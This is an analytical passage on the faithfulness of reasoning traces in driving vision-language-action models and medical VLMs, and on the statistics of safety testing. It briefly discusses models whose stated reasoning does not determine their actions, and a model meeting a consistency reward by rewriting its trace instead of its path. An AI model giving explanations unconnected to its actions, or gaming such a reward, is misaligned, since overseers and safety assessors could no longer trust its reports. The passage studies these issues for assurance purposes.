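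Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess the behavioural kind from the traces and paths that a model produces. The mechanistic kind requires the trace to be a working part of the computation, so that changing it changes the path accordingly. In their formal version, the model works through a chain:

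$$\text{images} \rightarrow \text{scene description} \rightarrow \text{justification} \rightarrow \text{manoeuvre} \rightarrow \text{path}$$

Each stage depends only on the one before it. The behavioural test checks the four links in this chain, and also whether the path fits the justification. If $R(u,v)$ is 1 when stages $u$ and $v$ are consistent and 0 when they are not, the trace as a whole scores

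$$F = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so a single inconsistency reduces the score to 0. Foutter and colleagues show that a mechanistically faithful model would always score 1 if the checks were perfect. The reverse does not hold, because a model can write a consistent trace and still compute the path by another route.

A mechanistic standard that lets the images affect the car's path only through the reasoning trace is probably too strict for a real car. "Slow down for the pedestrian" does not specify the curve of the road or the distance to the kerb, so the path must also depend directly on the images. A more realistic requirement is that the trace determines the choice of manoeuvre and the images supply the details.

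### Editing the trace at the crossing

An intervention test checks the second premise directly. Researchers run the model at the crossing and record its trace and path. They then replace "yield to the pedestrian" with "proceed", keep the images and motion history fixed, and have the model plan again. The average displacement between the original path points $w_i$ and the new ones $w'_i$ is

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert w'_i - w_i \rVert$$

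where $H$ is the number of points. Suppose the original path brakes from 10 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared, while the new one keeps the same speed. After one, two and three seconds, the paths are 1.5, 6 and 13.5 metres apart, an average of 7 metres. If the model ignores the trace, the average is close to zero.

The test needs a paraphrase as a control, because any change of wording might shift the path slightly. If "give way to the person crossing" moves the path by 0.3 metres and "proceed" moves it by 0.5, only 0.2 metres are due to the change in meaning.

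A large displacement shows that the trace influences the car's path, but not that the car is safe. If a car follows a "proceed" trace while a pedestrian is in view, it hits her. A car that slows despite the trace is safer, even though the trace explains its behavior poorly. A manufacturer therefore needs traces to be faithful when it uses them as evidence, but should not treat following the trace as a safety goal in itself.

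### Driving without the trace

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving samples with matching traces. They trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, withholding different information from each. The text input contained the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal. On a standard driving test, where higher scores are better, the results over three seconds were:

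| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text input and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images and text input, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Text input only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning, no text input | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Training the model to write reasoning traces did not improve its driving, and neither did giving it images. This is partly a weakness of the test, because the model could score well without images by continuing its recent motion towards the goal, which left little room for traces to improve the score.

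The researchers also edited traces directly, replacing the overall driving decision in each with an incompatible one from another scene. The closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. Some paths may have changed, since the score measures only how good a path is, but a model that followed the incompatible decisions would very likely have scored much lower.

In another test, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned path switched sides, but the reasoning trace still correctly supported the original direction. They found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

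The attention measurements are harder to interpret. In the final layer of a related version, about 27% of the path tokens' attention went to the text input, 19% to the trace and less than 2% to the images. Yet swapping the decision barely affected the score. Attention to a trace does not establish that the output depends on it, and the same is true of attention to part of an X-ray.

### Four models, five edits

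Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, took four finished driving models and edited their traces. This October study used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, and they blanked the cameras to provide a scale for each model. The table gives average displacements in metres:

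| Model and test data | Delete trace | Replace with dots | Rewrite decision | Negate decision | Use another scene's decision | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

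Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This is not surprising for ORION, because its planner uses a special planning token instead of the written words. Only one of the three changes in meaning strongly affected Alpamayo-R1.

Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to all three, but deleting its reasoning trace changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. This suggests that the model usually bases its decision on its other inputs, and that the trace has a noticeable effect mainly when it contradicts them.

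The largest effect, 0.64 metres, is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since blanking the cameras also removes the lanes and kerbs, which no trace describes fully. The average also mixes large and small manoeuvres. Half a metre is a substantial response to changing "nudge left" into "nudge right", but a negligible one to changing "stop" into "proceed". A safety case for the crossing would need the results for stopping alone and evidence that the path moved in the direction of the new decision.

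The researchers also compared unedited traces with the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's trace described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. The path matched the trace in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, close to the 50% expected by chance.

AutoVLA's traces therefore agree with its paths, although their meaning has little influence on those paths. Alpamayo 1.5's traces have more influence but agree with its paths less. The study may overstate this disagreement because it counts a contradiction when a car nudges left on a road that bends right but still ends up to the right of where it started.

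When the researchers erased an object mentioned in a reasoning trace, the new trace no longer mentioned it, but the new path did not always match the new trace.

### CausalDriveBench and the disagreement over Alpamayo 1.5

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace had no effect on its path. The September study used one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's trace with five others, which described a pedestrian approaching, a red light that required emergency braking, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn. If the trace determined the path, the five paths should have diverged.

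Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together across the new traces, even when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history. The traces also had no effect on OpenREAD, a second driving model, as long as it had the images. They had some effect when it had only the motion history, and its paths spread out clearly when it had neither input. OpenREAD can therefore use a trace but hardly does so when it has better information. The traces had no effect on two general-purpose VLMs either, and both produced unusable paths without the images.

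Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5. In the September study, Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye, and a shift of 0.64 metres is easy to miss on a plot that covers tens of metres. They also used a single scene, which may not be typical. It came from nuScenes, whereas Manalu's team, in the October study, used the data format for which NVIDIA built the model. Manalu's team also edited the model's own sentences, which may affect it more than explanations from outside. The October result is the better estimate of the average effect because it covers hundreds of scenes, uses a paraphrase control and measures distances. The September result shows that the effect can be absent, including in a case where the trace called for emergency braking.

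The rest of CausalDriveBench tests whether models can answer questions about causes, such as whether the car would have continued if the light had been red. Across 13 models, the accuracy of these answers barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned paths (r = −0.1). A developer therefore cannot assume that a model with good explanations also plans well. But the correlation is across models, so it does not show whether any one model's reasoning affects its path.

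### When reasoning makes medical answers worse

A medical VLM writes its reasoning and then its answer in the same text, so the reasoning can influence the answer more directly than it can influence the actions of a car with a separate action expert. This influence helps only if the reasoning is correct.

In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer medical image questions either directly or after reasoning step by step. Reasoning step by step lowered the score in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The average loss ranged from 1.4 percentage points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for Hulu-Med, a medical model. On general benchmarks, by contrast, Qwen3-VL did better with step-by-step reasoning.

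The proposed explanation is a "medical perception bottleneck". The model first describes what it detects, then relies increasingly on its own text, as report-writing models also do. For the patient with the pneumothorax, it might wrongly write early on that the lung markings reach the chest wall. It could then reason logically from that mistake to "no pneumothorax".

To test this explanation, the researchers gave four models a box around the relevant region and a description from an expert-level model. On SLAKE, a medical benchmark, the accuracies in per cent were:

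| Model | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with help | Step by step, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0 | 68.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0 | 75.8 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4 | 63.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |

The help closed the gap for three models and narrowed it for Hulu-Med. Blurring the images harmed step-by-step answers more than direct ones, and wrong boxes and descriptions also made step-by-step answers worse. These results fit the explanation, but an expert description may contain the answer itself, in which case a model could improve without better perception or reasoning. Part of the gap could also come from the answer format, particularly in models trained to give short answers, because one prompt asked for a single word or phrase and the other for reasoning with a marked final answer.

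In the driving experiments, the weak point of the argument for traces is the second premise, that the reason determined the action, but in medicine it may be the third. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest how a faithful trace could do harm by passing an early mistake on to the answer. A radiologist reading such a trace would find a clear argument for the wrong conclusion. Wu and colleagues did not measure faithfulness directly, however, because they did not edit the models' own traces.

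### Taking traces from a rule-based planner

One response to unfaithful traces is to train on better ones. People or other models usually write the training traces after the event, so the traces may not contain the real reasons for a manoeuvre. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rule-based planners, programs that choose a path by following explicit rules.

Researchers ran three such planners in simulation and recorded their internal calculations. A converter turned each record into text describing the scene, the active constraint, the candidate manoeuvres and the decision. In one example, a red light is 11.6 metres ahead and the required gap is 12.9 metres, so the planner brakes at 0.28 metres per second squared. The text is faithful to the planner because it comes from the calculation that produced the path.

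The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B to write the trace and the path from camera images. With three cameras, training on paths alone gave an average path error of 0.47 metres over three seconds. Adding detailed traces reduced this to 0.26 metres and lowered the share of paths with a large error from 8.3% to 6.4%. Training with shorter traces produced most of the gain.

The trained model's reasoning trace may not be faithful even though the planner's is, because the model learns to imitate both the trace and the path and can get both right without basing the path on the trace. Its lower error does not show that the path depends on the trace, since practice in writing about gaps and red lights could improve the model's grasp of the scene either way. An intervention test could check for this dependence, for example by changing the red light's distance in the trace from 11.6 to 40 metres and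 measuring whether the car brakes later. Gao and colleagues do not report such a test, and they recommend the method for training and diagnosis, combined with other checks before safety-critical use.

The method restores a sound source of training traces. A manufacturer that needs a faithful record in the car could let the rule-based planner drive and keep its log, but the planner would then need a separate perception system to detect the pedestrian.

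### Training for consistency

Another response is to reward the model when its trace and path agree. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to check the five pairs of stages described earlier, and used its verdicts as a reward alongside path accuracy. With this reward, 61.4% of outputs on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training for path accuracy and format alone. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres versus 4.17.

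Google's Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates as consistent. Gemini's agreement with the majority of four human annotators reduces this concern. It ranged from 87% to 95% of the clear cases, depending on the pair.

The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both its reasoning trace and its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five and three scenes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

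A model can also earn a reward for agreement between its reasoning trace and its planned path by changing either one. If the trace reads "yield" for a pedestrian but the path continues at full speed, the model can slow down or change the trace to "proceed". Only slowing down protects the pedestrian, and neither change requires the path to depend on the trace.

Alpamayo 1.5 offers some evidence that further training can make a model's actions depend more on its stated reasoning. According to Manalu and colleagues, it has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but received additional reinforcement learning, and it reacted more consistently to changes in meaning. Chembu and colleagues report that the reward included consistency between reasoning and action. They suspect that this reward also made the model worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% of their causal questions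 correctly, compared with 71% for the related general model Cosmos-Reason-2. They did not retrain the model with a different reward, so the cause remains uncertain.

Consistency training restores agreement between the stated reasoning and the action, which makes traces less misleading. It may also increase faithfulness, but the manufacturer has to measure that separately with intervention tests.

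### Traces for debugging only

A manufacturer can also use reasoning traces only to find problems, without assuming that the stated reasoning determines the action. Suppose a car fails to slow for a pedestrian behind a van in 50 of 10,000 simulated approaches to a crossing, and 30 of the 50 traces contain "the crossing is clear". Engineers could start by checking whether the model fails to detect people behind vans, using tests with altered images to confirm or reject that explanation.

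Despite the experimental results, engineers can reasonably use traces as clues when investigating failures, because an unfaithful trace wastes their time but does not enter the safety case as proof. In the Manalu study, the traces stopped mentioning objects that the researchers had erased, which gives some reason to expect useful clues. But engineers who investigate only the failures with suspicious traces would miss cases where the trace is correct and the path is wrong.

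### Which claims a trace can support

The value of a trace in a safety case depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the trace contributes | What else the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported a pedestrian at a given moment. | Direct evidence, if the car stored the trace | Protection of the log against changes |
| The model's text depends on the pedestrian. | Part of the evidence | Matched scenes with and without her |
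| The trace explains why the car slowed. | The explanation under test | Intervention tests on the version in the car, with separate results for stopping |
| The car slowed because of the pedestrian. | Almost nothing by itself | Paths from matched scenes with and without her |
| The car yields to half-hidden pedestrians. | Almost nothing | Paths from enough varied approaches |

The last two claims matter most for safety, and a manufacturer can support both without a reasoning trace. A driving model can therefore have a good safety case even if its trace has no effect on its path, provided the case does not rely on the trace.

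Reasoning traces are more useful as evidence against a system than for it. If the trace reads "stop for the pedestrian" and the car continues at full speed, at least one of the trace and the action is wrong, and an assessor can ask for an explanation without knowing how the model works. If the two agree, both may still be wrong, as when the trace reads "the crossing is clear" and the car drives on towards a pedestrian.

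After a collision, the trace may not explain why the car chose its path. Investigators could test whether the trace influenced that choice by replaying the recorded images and motion history with an edited trace and checking whether the path changes. This requires the car to have stored those inputs, the exact model version and the random noise from which the action expert started, because different noise could change the path on its own.

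## How much testing a safety claim needs

A manufacturer that cannot use the reasoning trace as proof has to show through tests that its car yields to half-hidden pedestrians. A car with a small failure rate can get through 2,000 approaches without a failure by luck, so even after that result the manufacturer needs to work out how high the rate could be.

### What a test without failures proves

Let $p$ be the probability that the car fails to slow on any one approach. If the approaches are independent, the probability of $n$ approaches without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

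$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A car with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

After 2,000 approaches without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.15%, or about one in 670. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the manufacturer needs 30,000 approaches without a failure. If the car fails once, the numerator used to calculate the limit rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the manufacturer needs about 47,000 approaches in total, with no second failure.

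Kalra and Paddock (2016) apply the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. They start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

$$\frac{3}{1.09 / 100{,}000{,}000} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If no one died in that time, the developer could rule out a death rate higher than that of human drivers, but not show that the cars were safer. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

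In the medical example, each patient with a pneumothorax counts as one trial. If a model finds the pneumothorax in all of 59 such patients, the result supports a sensitivity above 95%, because a model with exactly 95% sensitivity would find all 59 with a probability of $0.95^{59}$, just under 0.05. The invented hospital, where one emergency X-ray in 100 shows a pneumothorax, would collect 59 cases in about seven months. But if only 15 of them are small, the model could still miss up to 18% of small pneumothoraces at the same confidence level.

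All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the 30,000 approaches are 1,000 variations on each of 30 streets. A model that misses the pedestrian on one street because of the light will probably miss her in many variations of that street. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each group, and $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With $m = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the 30,000 approaches give only about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Adding streets would lower that limit far more than adding variations on the same streets.

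### Benchmark scores and failure rates

The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. A benchmark score averages a model's results over a fixed set of cases, whereas a failure rate in use is the number of dangerous errors per mile or per patient under real operating conditions. If the benchmark contains few emergencies, a model can score higher than another and still make more dangerous errors.

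*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) digitally inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path in 4,273 real driving scenes. The vehicle would reach the object in 0.5 to 2 seconds. The study compared each model's plan with and without the object, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

The six models mostly failed to avoid the collision. In the best result, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were still unsafe. The improvement from seeing the object was nearly the same without the cases where even hard braking would have been too late.

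For one model, ReCogDrive, the researchers tested the versions from three successive stages of training. The last column gives the increase in the share of safe plans when the model could see a stationary car, for speeds below 20 km/h and two seconds' distance:

| Version of ReCogDrive | Score on the NAVSIM benchmark | Gain in safe plans, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| VLM trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | 10.4 |
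| After imitating human drivers | 86.5 | 4.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 3.3 |

A car maker choosing by benchmark score would have picked the version that reacted least. The first drop may be due to the path planner, which also changed at that point.

Further training had the opposite effect. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained the middle version further on edited scenes, and its average gain in safe plans across all the inserted objects rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. Its NAVSIM score fell from 86.2 to 86.0 in the team's own evaluation, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have judged the model slightly worse.

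### Recorded scenes and simulated driving

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, and developers compare it with the path that the car actually took. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 metres for Alpamayo 2 Super on 1,434 challenging samples. The model proposes six paths for each sample, and the measure, called minADE₆, keeps only the closest:

$$\text{minADE}_6 = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\ \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \lVert w_i^{(k)} - w_i^{*} \rVert$$

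Here $w_i^{(k)}$ is point $i$ on the $k$-th proposed path, and $w_i^{*}$ is where the car really was at that moment.

At the crossing, the sample would still get an excellent score if one proposed path stopped for the pedestrian and the other five hit her. A path can also have a small distance error and still hit her, for example if the recorded driver stopped one metre short of her and the path ends two metres further on. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) therefore also counts how often the car's planned outline overlaps another road user.

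In a closed-loop test, the model's plan moves the car, and the model then plans again from the new position. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, runs these tests in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives, rendering new camera images as the car moves. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) explains that a small planning error can change what the model observes next and so create further risk. At the crossing, a car that drifted towards the parked van would have an even worse view of the pedestrian.

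Alpamayo 2 Super has an AlpaSim Score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, meaning that it drives an average of 1.5 kilometres per incident. Incidents include collisions, close encounters and road departures. That rate would be intolerable on a public road, but NVIDIA describes the scenes as rare and difficult, so the score is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic. The result does show that a model whose best path is, on average, within a metre of the recorded one can still have frequent incidents when it controls the car.

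The simulator's rules determine which incidents count. According to Kim and colleagues, AlpaSim counts front and side impacts as at-fault collisions but excludes rear ones. A car could therefore brake hard for a pedestrian that isn't there and cause a rear collision without being counted as at fault.

NVIDIA's figures are also weak evidence that Alpamayo 2 is safer than its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5. The path error fell by 5 millimetres, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. The AlpaSim Score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13. If the ranges are standard errors, the uncertainty of the difference is about 0.16, which is larger than the difference of 0.13. In the ReactBench test with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, seeing the pedestrian increased the share of safe plans by 35.7 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 but only 15.9 for Alpamayo 2.

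ReactBench is itself an open-loop test, so a model that would have braked harder at its next plan gets no credit for it. This probably exaggerates the failures somewhat. But *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a similar weakness in closed loop. In early experiments for its AlpaSim challenge entry, the model lost most of its points to at-fault collisions, mainly with slow or stopped vehicles that it had not begun to brake for.

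Open-loop tests take few resources and can find bad plans, but they are a poor substitute for closed-loop tests. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that earlier research found only a limited correlation between the two kinds of results and covered only the simplest simulated towns and manoeuvres.

### One finding or a whole report

A pneumothorax detector can raise one kind of false alarm, but a model that drafts whole reports can raise many. Suppose it could mention any of 100 findings, all absent in a healthy patient, and its specificity for each is 99%. If the errors are independent, the share of healthy patients' reports with at least one false finding is

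$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. To keep this share to 5%, the specificity for each finding would have to be about 99.95%.

Errors in reports are unlikely to be independent. If a model checks each image for 100 findings that are all absent, 99% specificity means an average of one false finding per report, but the share of faulty reports can range from 1% to 100%. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of images, perhaps because they are badly blurred, only 1% of reports are faulty, and each contains 100 false findings. If no two errors fall on the same image, every report contains exactly one. A manufacturer therefore has to count errors in complete drafts, because the share of faulty reports cannot be calculated from tests of single findings.

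False findings probably cluster in the same drafts, because a model drafting a report builds on the text it has already written. For a given number of false findings, clustering would mean fewer faulty drafts, but the errors in each would be consistent with each other, so a radiologist might find them more believable.

The clinical severity of errors matters as much as their number. Of 63 faulty drafts, 60 might mention an old scar that nobody would treat, while three report a pneumothorax in a healthy patient. The manufacturer needs a separate limit for dangerous errors like those three, because the total could fall even as they increased.

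Omissions are harder to test because the test needs enough patients with each finding. For a finding that appears in one X-ray in 10,000, the invented hospital would take 59 years to collect 59 cases. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, called it "infeasible" to test every finding (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*).

A manufacturer can make testing manageable by claiming less. According to Palmer, Aidoc's breakthrough designation covers First Read specifically for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings. At 59 positive cases per finding, testing all four would take 236 cases, which a group of hospitals could collect. The result would support claims about those four findings but not about the rest of the draft.

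### Tests with radiologists and patients

A drafting product's safety also depends on which errors radiologists correct. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same X-rays with and without the software, usually weeks apart so they don't remember the images. Researchers can include drafts they know are wrong. If 20 radiologists each receive ten drafts that wrongly deny a pneumothorax, and they sign 60 of the 200 without correcting the error, about 30% of such errors would reach the emergency doctor. However, participants know that someone is checking their work, and the share of sick patients is often much higher than on a normal shift. Both could make them more careful than usual.

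A shadow deployment, in which the treating clinicians do not see the model's drafts, tests the model on the normal mix of patients. Researchers need a reliable reference to check the drafts against. If they use the radiologist's signed report, a draft that misses a pneumothorax counts as correct when the radiologist missed it too.

A prospective trial can measure what happens to patients when clinicians use the software, but it must be large because serious errors are rare. Suppose the software cuts the share of pneumothoraces that radiologists miss from 8% to 4%. A randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 550 patients with a pneumothorax in each group. The invented hospital would take 11 years to find enough patients, and 11 such hospitals would take one year.

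The best published evidence from routine use is a prospective, non-randomised study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). It compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with AI drafts and the same number reported without. Average reporting time was 15.5% lower with the drafts, at 160 seconds instead of 189. Peer review of 800 X-ray studies found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. The model also flagged unexpected, clinically significant pneumothorax with 72.7% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

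The large sample makes the time saving credible, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than the drafts. The accuracy result is reassuring only about common errors. At the invented hospital's rate, 800 X-rays would include about eight with a pneumothorax, too few to detect even a doubling of the misses. The sensitivity of 72.7% means that the model missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases, so a radiologist could not rely on the lack of a flag to rule one out.

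Cognita's evidence is weaker. Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* that radiologists using the company's product interpreted chest X-rays 18% more efficiently and detected various findings 16% to 65% better. These figures come from the company's preliminary internal data, and Hall does not give the number of patients or radiologists.

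The detection figures are also ambiguous. If radiologists found 50 of 100 cases without the software, a 16% improvement could mean they found 58 with it (a relative increase) or 66 (an increase of 16 percentage points). Without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether radiologists became better at recognising disease or just reported it more often. The efficiency figure is plausible because it is close to the one from Huang and colleagues, but radiologists can also save time by checking the drafts less carefully.

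Better evidence may follow, since Palmer reports that radiology practices already use Cognita's and Aidoc's products in approved research studies.

### Patients, hospitals and roads outside the test

A good average can hide a dangerous result for a smaller group. Suppose a model misses 2% of pneumothoraces in 900 patients from one group and 12% in 100 patients from another. Its overall miss rate is 3%, so it passes a test with a 5% limit. To support a claim of sensitivity above 95% in each group, the manufacturer needs at least 59 cases from each.

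In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on five chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in women and Black patients, and even more often in Black women. The gap may differ in size for products that draft reports, because the models in the study only detected findings. The study is still a good reason to test those products by demographic group, since they learn from similar X-rays and reports.

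Hospitals differ too. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models' strengths depend largely on where their training data came from, such as outpatient centres, emergency rooms or intensive care units. A model trained mostly on outpatients, who can usually stand for an X-ray, may do worse with intensive care patients, because air in the chest collects in a different place when a patient is lying down. Hong also found the models generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

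Driving models have the same difficulty with unfamiliar data. In *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, a 2026 report on a driving foundation model, an object-detection component trained on one set of road recordings scored 34.1 on that set and 16.5 on another. Training on both sets raised the score on the second set to 41.9. The sets also differ in their cameras and labels, so differences in the roads account for only part of the drop.

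The main track of NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge uses scenes from nine countries, including Japan, Germany and the United States. A car maker that plans to sell in India or Brazil would have to collect its own scenes, showing local vehicles and how people there cross the road.

### What Waymo's crash record proves

Crash records from cars in service come from real streets, so they don't depend on how closely a simulator matches them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the 4.06 that Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives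 for human drivers.

Chance cannot plausibly explain why Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The researchers had to decide from written descriptions which incidents a person would have reported, and could have misjudged some. But even if they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, its rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

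The benefit varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur. The cars also often travel empty, which lowers the number of injuries in a crash and may explain part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes.

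Fifty million miles are enough to support a claim about crashes but not about deaths. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, still short of the 275 million needed.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) measures a whole system, including lidar, radar, a separate check on the planned path and Waymo's choice of streets, and limits its results to the driverless vehicles studied. If Waymo's VLM misjudged one rare scene in ten and the other components corrected 99% of those errors, the car would go wrong in one rare scene in 1,000. Another maker's car with the same VLM but without those components would go wrong in one in ten. To measure the VLM's own contribution, Waymo would have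 to compare cars with and without it, or record how often the other components correct it.

The crash data also end in December 2024, so they are stronger evidence about the software Waymo used until then than about any model it has added since.

### Replacing miles with simulation or earlier evidence

Developers can object that nobody needs to drive 275 million miles, because most of those miles are uneventful. They can instead break the overall rate of failures per mile, $\lambda$, into situations:

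$$\lambda = \sum_s e_s\, p_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the average number of times per mile the car meets situation $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability that it fails there. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles. If 30,000 independent simulated approaches produce no failure, $p_s$ is at most one in 10,000, and this situation causes at most one failure per 100 million miles. Supporting the same limit through ordinary driving would take 300 million failure-free miles.

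This does reduce the testing needed, but the developer has to know how often the situation occurs on the road, and the sum leaves out dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Simulated approaches also have to predict real ones. If the developer repeats 300 of them on a test track and the results always agree, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of approaches. That is 100 times the failure rate the developer wants to claim, so the track comparison limits the claim more than the number of simulations does.

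Simulators can contain mistakes of their own, as AlpaSim did during the 2026 challenge. Some scenes recorded violations even when a car followed the path from the original drive. In one track, the software did not check whether cars had left the road. NVIDIA and the other organisers corrected the first fault and, in October, another that had produced false failures, then rescored the existing entries. Many teams were using AlpaSim and could report problems, whereas a car maker's private simulator may have similar faults and far fewer people to find them.

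Simulation can also make real miles more informative. NVIDIA claims that adding AlpaSim runs reduces the variance of key real-world measurements by up to 83%. If that full reduction applied, each real mile would provide as much information as almost six miles without simulation, and 275 million miles would fall to about 47 million. But 83% is the company's own best figure, and the method works only to the extent that simulated and real results are correlated. Developers can check this correlation for frequent events such as hard braking, but checking it for deaths would require the large amount of real driving that the method is meant to avoid.

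Evidence from an earlier version of the car can also reduce the requirement. If the old version drove 200 million miles without a death, the developer needs only another 75 million, provided the new version is equally safe. Alpamayo 2 had better benchmark scores than Alpamayo 1.5 but braked less for a standing pedestrian, so a developer who gave it full credit for its predecessor's record would have been too optimistic. A more cautious developer might count a tenth of the old miles, which leaves 255 million to drive.

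## Runtime monitors and human review

Tests can rarely show that a complex model is safe enough by itself, so manufacturers also try to catch its errors during use. The argument is that a manufacturer may use a model too complex to assure if a simpler component, which engineers can assure, prevents its dangerous outputs.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for a dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. What they call the trustworthiness perspective instead seeks assurance for the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They doubt that this is enough for serious risks, because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates and nobody understands trained neural networks well enough to supply the missing evidence. They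 accept that many systems need some of both.

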